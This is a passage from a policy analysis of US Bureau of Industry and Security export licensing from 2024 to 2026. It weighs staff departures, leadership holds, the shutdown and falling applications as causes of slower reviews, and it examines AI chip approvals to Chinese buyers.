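The loss in Export Administration, the division that reviews applications, is less certain. Reporters compared LinkedIn profiles and BIS's website with a March 2024 budget document, interviewed people familiar with the changes, and concluded that nearly a fifth of 218 employees, or about 43 people, had left. The count does not subtract replacements, and some turnover is normal. At 10% a year, the rate assumed in the earlier staffing example, a staff of 218 would lose 41 people in two years. However, the reporters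 wrote that most of the turnover occurred in the previous year, which would make the rate about twice as high.

The loss of experience is clearer. Ten of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, and some had three different leaders. At least 13 officials at division director level or above left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing, and nine of the 13 had worked at BIS for a decade or more. Unnamed sources say at least 15 licensing officers and several engineers also left. Two unnamed former senior officials had warned in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technology areas.

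BIS's technology supply chain office restricts risky foreign technology inside the United States and does not process export licences. It lost about half of its roughly 85 people, according to one unnamed source, so the fall of 101 staff overstates the loss of licensing staff. The office's executive director, Liz Cannon, resigned in January 2026 after senior officials pressed her to go, according to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*.

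Accounts differ on why people left. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". An unnamed person familiar with BIS's operations told Transport Topics that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

The same person said that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. Kessler, who heads the bureau, did not mention that target in his prepared testimony on 14 July, so it is unclear whether BIS met it. He said enforcement had 299 positions, 52 more than at the end of fiscal 2024, but gave no such figure for licensing officers.

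### Processing times before and after the departures

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The fiscal 2023 figures come from *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report in Maritime Professional.

| Period | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
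| Calendar 2024 | Not in the report | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

Of the 24-day increase, 22 days came before 2025, when the departures began. Critics tend to leave out the middle row, which makes the whole increase look like the present administration's doing. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) compares 62 days with 38, as does a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

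The 60-day figure is not well documented, though. It appears in one sentence of a report by officials who benefit from a high figure for 2024, and Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report in July 2026.

Harder applications are the most likely reason for the rise in 2024. Disputes over the October 2023 chip rules had already overwhelmed the Operating Committee by January 2024, and two unnamed industry officials told Export Compliance Daily that the same rules had worsened an existing shortage of licensing officers. But BIS does not publish the hours its officers spend on each type of case, so nobody outside the bureau can confirm this explanation.

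Exporters report much longer waits than the official average. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 22% said their reviews stayed within the legal limit. In July, Zheng's survey of 31 companies for the US-China Business Council found that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

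Both could be right. If BIS decided 80% of applications in 28 days and the other 20% in 198, the average would be 62 days. A company that mostly exports advanced technology might have all its applications in the slower group. The average also excludes applications that BIS has held for two years without a decision.

The two surveys suggest that some companies waited a very long time, but neither shows how common the delays are. Trade associations distributed the CSIS questionnaire to their members, two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor firms, and companies with a grievance had more reason to answer. Kate Koren, one of the CSIS survey's two authors, worked at BIS until January 2026.

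Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025, according to association figures reported by Transport Topics. This is twice the 2023 average, but that average covers every kind of export. A person familiar with BIS's operations pointed out that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, so these were not ordinary sales.

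### The pause and the under secretary's review

In early February 2025, BIS stopped processing new applications without announcing it. Licensing officers confirmed to lawyers that they had been told to "hold without action" everything filed after 5 February, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. Reporters at Export Compliance Daily then found applications on BIS's tracking website that had been on hold and had since gone to other departments for review, so the evidence for the pause does not depend on anonymous sources.

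Three unnamed people said that James Rockas, then the acting under secretary in charge of BIS, had asked to examine many of the licence applications himself. An unnamed former official wrote to senators that staff were printing out cases on which the agencies already agreed so that Rockas could decide them, and called this a violation of the export control law.

BIS lifted the pause and reimposed it several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). In June a BIS official named Mooney told an advisory committee that licences were moving, though slowly, and that new administrations usually review the rules they inherit.

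The timing suggests that staff departures did not start the backlog. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) described a backlog on 20 February, when only a few senior people had left. By August thousands of applications had stalled, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. Nvidia's H20 chips were among the exports affected. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly confirmed in July that the government would allow the sales, but two weeks later BIS had issued no licences. A shortage of engineers is unlikely to explain that delay, because senior officials had already decided to allow the sales.

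Jeffrey Kessler became under secretary in March 2025. One current and two former employees, all unnamed, said he personally screened every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Several unnamed people gave Transport Topics a slightly different account, in which he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence and had a computer system that let him block them.

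The second account is easier to believe. BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025. Spending one minute on each would take Kessler about two hours a day, and spending five minutes would take about ten hours. He could not have read every file closely, but he could have scanned a list and held the applications that worried him.

The person familiar with BIS's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. White House spokesman Kush Desai called the bureau's approach "nimble and hands-on". Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed Kessler's job during Trump's first term, said Kessler took national security very seriously and praised his use of strict case-by-case conditions instead of national caps on chip exports.

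CSIS found signs of both a hold on approvals and a shortage of staff. Several exporters said applications for China seemed to wait at the final approval stage. Reviewers have finished by then, so hiring more of them would not shorten that wait. But exporters also reported long waits before BIS assigned a licensing officer, and too few staff who understood semiconductors. Hiring more engineers would help with both of these problems.

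A hold on licences for China cannot explain all the delays. The median review took 210 days for companies that named China as a main market, but still took 135 days for the others, though there were only seven of them. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant, told Reuters in 2025 that he had seen delays for radars, sensors and sonar going to Latin America.

Other named observers placed more blame on staff losses. Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative, said clients were struggling to get licences because of cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025). Koren also blamed turnover, along with leaders who were unsure whether to restrict technology or promote sales. Even officers with engineering expertise cannot finish a review if they don't know the policy.

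Personal control at the top also puts small exporters at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to have direct access to senior officials. Companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Unnamed industry sources said that Kessler told companies to call him if they wanted a licence approved.

### Fewer applications and the shutdown

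BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. The drop from 2024 was roughly 25%, according to two unnamed people cited in Transport Topics. A person familiar with BIS's operations said the number fell because companies had submitted 15% fewer applications and the government had shut down for 43 days from 1 October.

Fewer applications and the shutdown can together account for the whole fall. The shutdown took up 12% of the year. If BIS received 15% fewer applications and lost 12% of its working time, its output would be 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.75 of the previous year's, a drop of about 25%.

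Staff departures can explain the fall in applications processed since 2023 equally well. Export Administration processed 174 applications per post in fiscal 2023. If it lost 43 of its 218 people and the remaining 175 kept up that rate, they would process 30,450 applications, almost exactly the total for 2025.

Both calculations use assumptions that favour a large effect. The shutdown calculation assumes that BIS does no licensing for 43 days and never catches up. The departures calculation assumes that all 43 people leave before the year begins and are not replaced. The totals alone are consistent with either explanation, so the stage at which applications wait is important evidence.

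The anonymous figures also suggest that the backlog grew. If in 2024 BIS processed as many applications as it received, the two percentages mean that in 2025 it received about 4,000 more than it processed, or seven weeks' work.

A fall in applications should shorten the wait, so it cannot explain why reviews became slower. Delays may have caused part of the fall. Some companies told CSIS that they had given up some sales because licensing was unpredictable, and 20% were reorganising their business to avoid particular entries on the control list.

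The shutdown could have added nearly 10 days to the year's average processing time. If each application takes 60 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has about 5,000 open at any time, and a complete 43-day stop would have delayed all of these as well as new arrivals. The effect would be smaller if BIS finished many of the delayed applications in 2026. BIS reasonably notes that it averaged 62 days despite the shutdown, since the average might otherwise have been lower than in 2024.

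Shutdowns have delayed licences before. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* described a heavy backlog after an earlier 35-day shutdown. But the 2025 shutdown cannot explain the applications that were already stuck in August 2025, or those still pending in July 2026 after more than a year.

### The end of "rubber-stamping"

Kessler told Congress that before the Trump administration, BIS was approving licences automatically, even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85% of applications and denied 2%. Automatic approval could explain those rates, but so could exporters rarely applying for licences they expected BIS to refuse.

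The best evidence on BIS licensing concerns companies on the Entity List. BIS granted more than 2,100 licences for these companies under President Biden, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, and 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The average fell from about 44 a month over Biden's four years to fewer than two a month because of policy, not a lack of staff.

But 2,100 licences in four years is about 525 a year, or 1.4% of the applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023. Treating these companies more strictly cannot have slowed thousands of other exports.

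BIS can be strict without long delays, because it can refuse a licence. A refusal gives the exporter reasons and a right to appeal, which a hold does not. If BIS's leaders wanted to stop certain exports while they settled their policy, they could have announced the hold and given an estimated end date, as CSIS recommends.

### The quality of the decisions

Slower reviews might be justified if they led to better decisions. Outsiders can seldom judge whether they do, because licence files are confidential. A rare exception came in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish details of applications to sell AI chips to Chinese companies (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

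By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips in 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Four of the buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports when each was added.

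| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the request | On the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 100% | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8% | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 100% | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 100% | No |

These buyers account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that Commerce had done any serious national security review. Tencent, the only one of the four on the Pentagon's list at the time, accounts for 17%. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026, but it quickly withdrew that version of the list and restored them in June, so BIS had at least some warning about them.

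A BIS spokesperson replied that the January 2026 rule had imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said that the reviews had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, which suggests that it gave the applications some scrutiny. But the published figures do not show what the reviewing agencies' engineers thought Tencent could do with 150,000 chips, or why Alibaba received so small a share of its request. Approved chips are not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

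BIS can discover some wrong approvals by visiting buyers. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,786 checks after shipment but only 54 before granting a licence. Those 54 amount to about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar 2025. Its summary does not give the number of checks that found a problem. Without that number and a random sample of exports, nobody can tell whether reviewers make fewer mistakes than in 2023.

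After Kessler's July testimony, two export lawyers noted in Red Flags Rising's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026) that he prefers to judge BIS by its enforcement. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. The increase in indictments is the more reliable sign of extra activity, because one large settlement can greatly increase the penalty total. A $95 million penalty on the software company Cadence made up 88% of BIS's administrative penalties in 2025. Neither figure measures the quality of licence reviews, since an agency could punish more smugglers and still approve exports it should have refused.

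Work other than licensing slowed too. BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. According to Warren's letter of late July 2026, it had added none since 9 October 2025. The trade truce that the US and Chinese presidents agreed that October is at least as likely a cause as a shortage of staff.

One episode suggests that BIS's leaders did not always use the expertise they had. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. Unnamed sources told Transport Topics that career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement. China responded with limits on rare earth exports, and BIS suspended the rule about six weeks after issuing it. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the claim that staff had warned Kessler.

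### Since July 2026

In a letter of 29 July, Warren asked Lutnick and Kessler how many people had left BIS, how many it had replaced, how many applications it had received, whether Kessler reviewed them himself and whether the dispute committees were meeting. The answers would provide much of the evidence needed to determine whether staff losses slowed licensing. She asked for a reply by 12 August, but it is unclear whether BIS sent one. Her figure of roughly 20% for staff losses at Commerce covers the whole department, so it is not evidence about BIS, although the bureau lost a similar share.

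Pressure on Commerce grew in November after reports that restricted Nvidia chips might have reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted controls on Megaspeed and that Commerce's delay frustrated him. Complaints about BIS usually come from exporters, opposition politicians or unnamed staff, so public criticism from another cabinet member is notable. But his complaint was about a restriction Commerce had not imposed, and it does not show whether BIS lacked staff or chose to wait. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before Congress, according to the International Business Times' *Nvidia Scandal Draws Congress Into China Chip Probe. Lutnick Agrees to Testify* (2026). President Trump said he had not lost confidence in Lutnick.

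BIS will soon have more applications to review. The remote-access rule of 16 November also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 38 engineers and technical experts that Kessler requested for Export Administration in 2027 would make technical assessments and licensing determinations for enforcement cases. His prepared testimony does not mention using them to review new applications.
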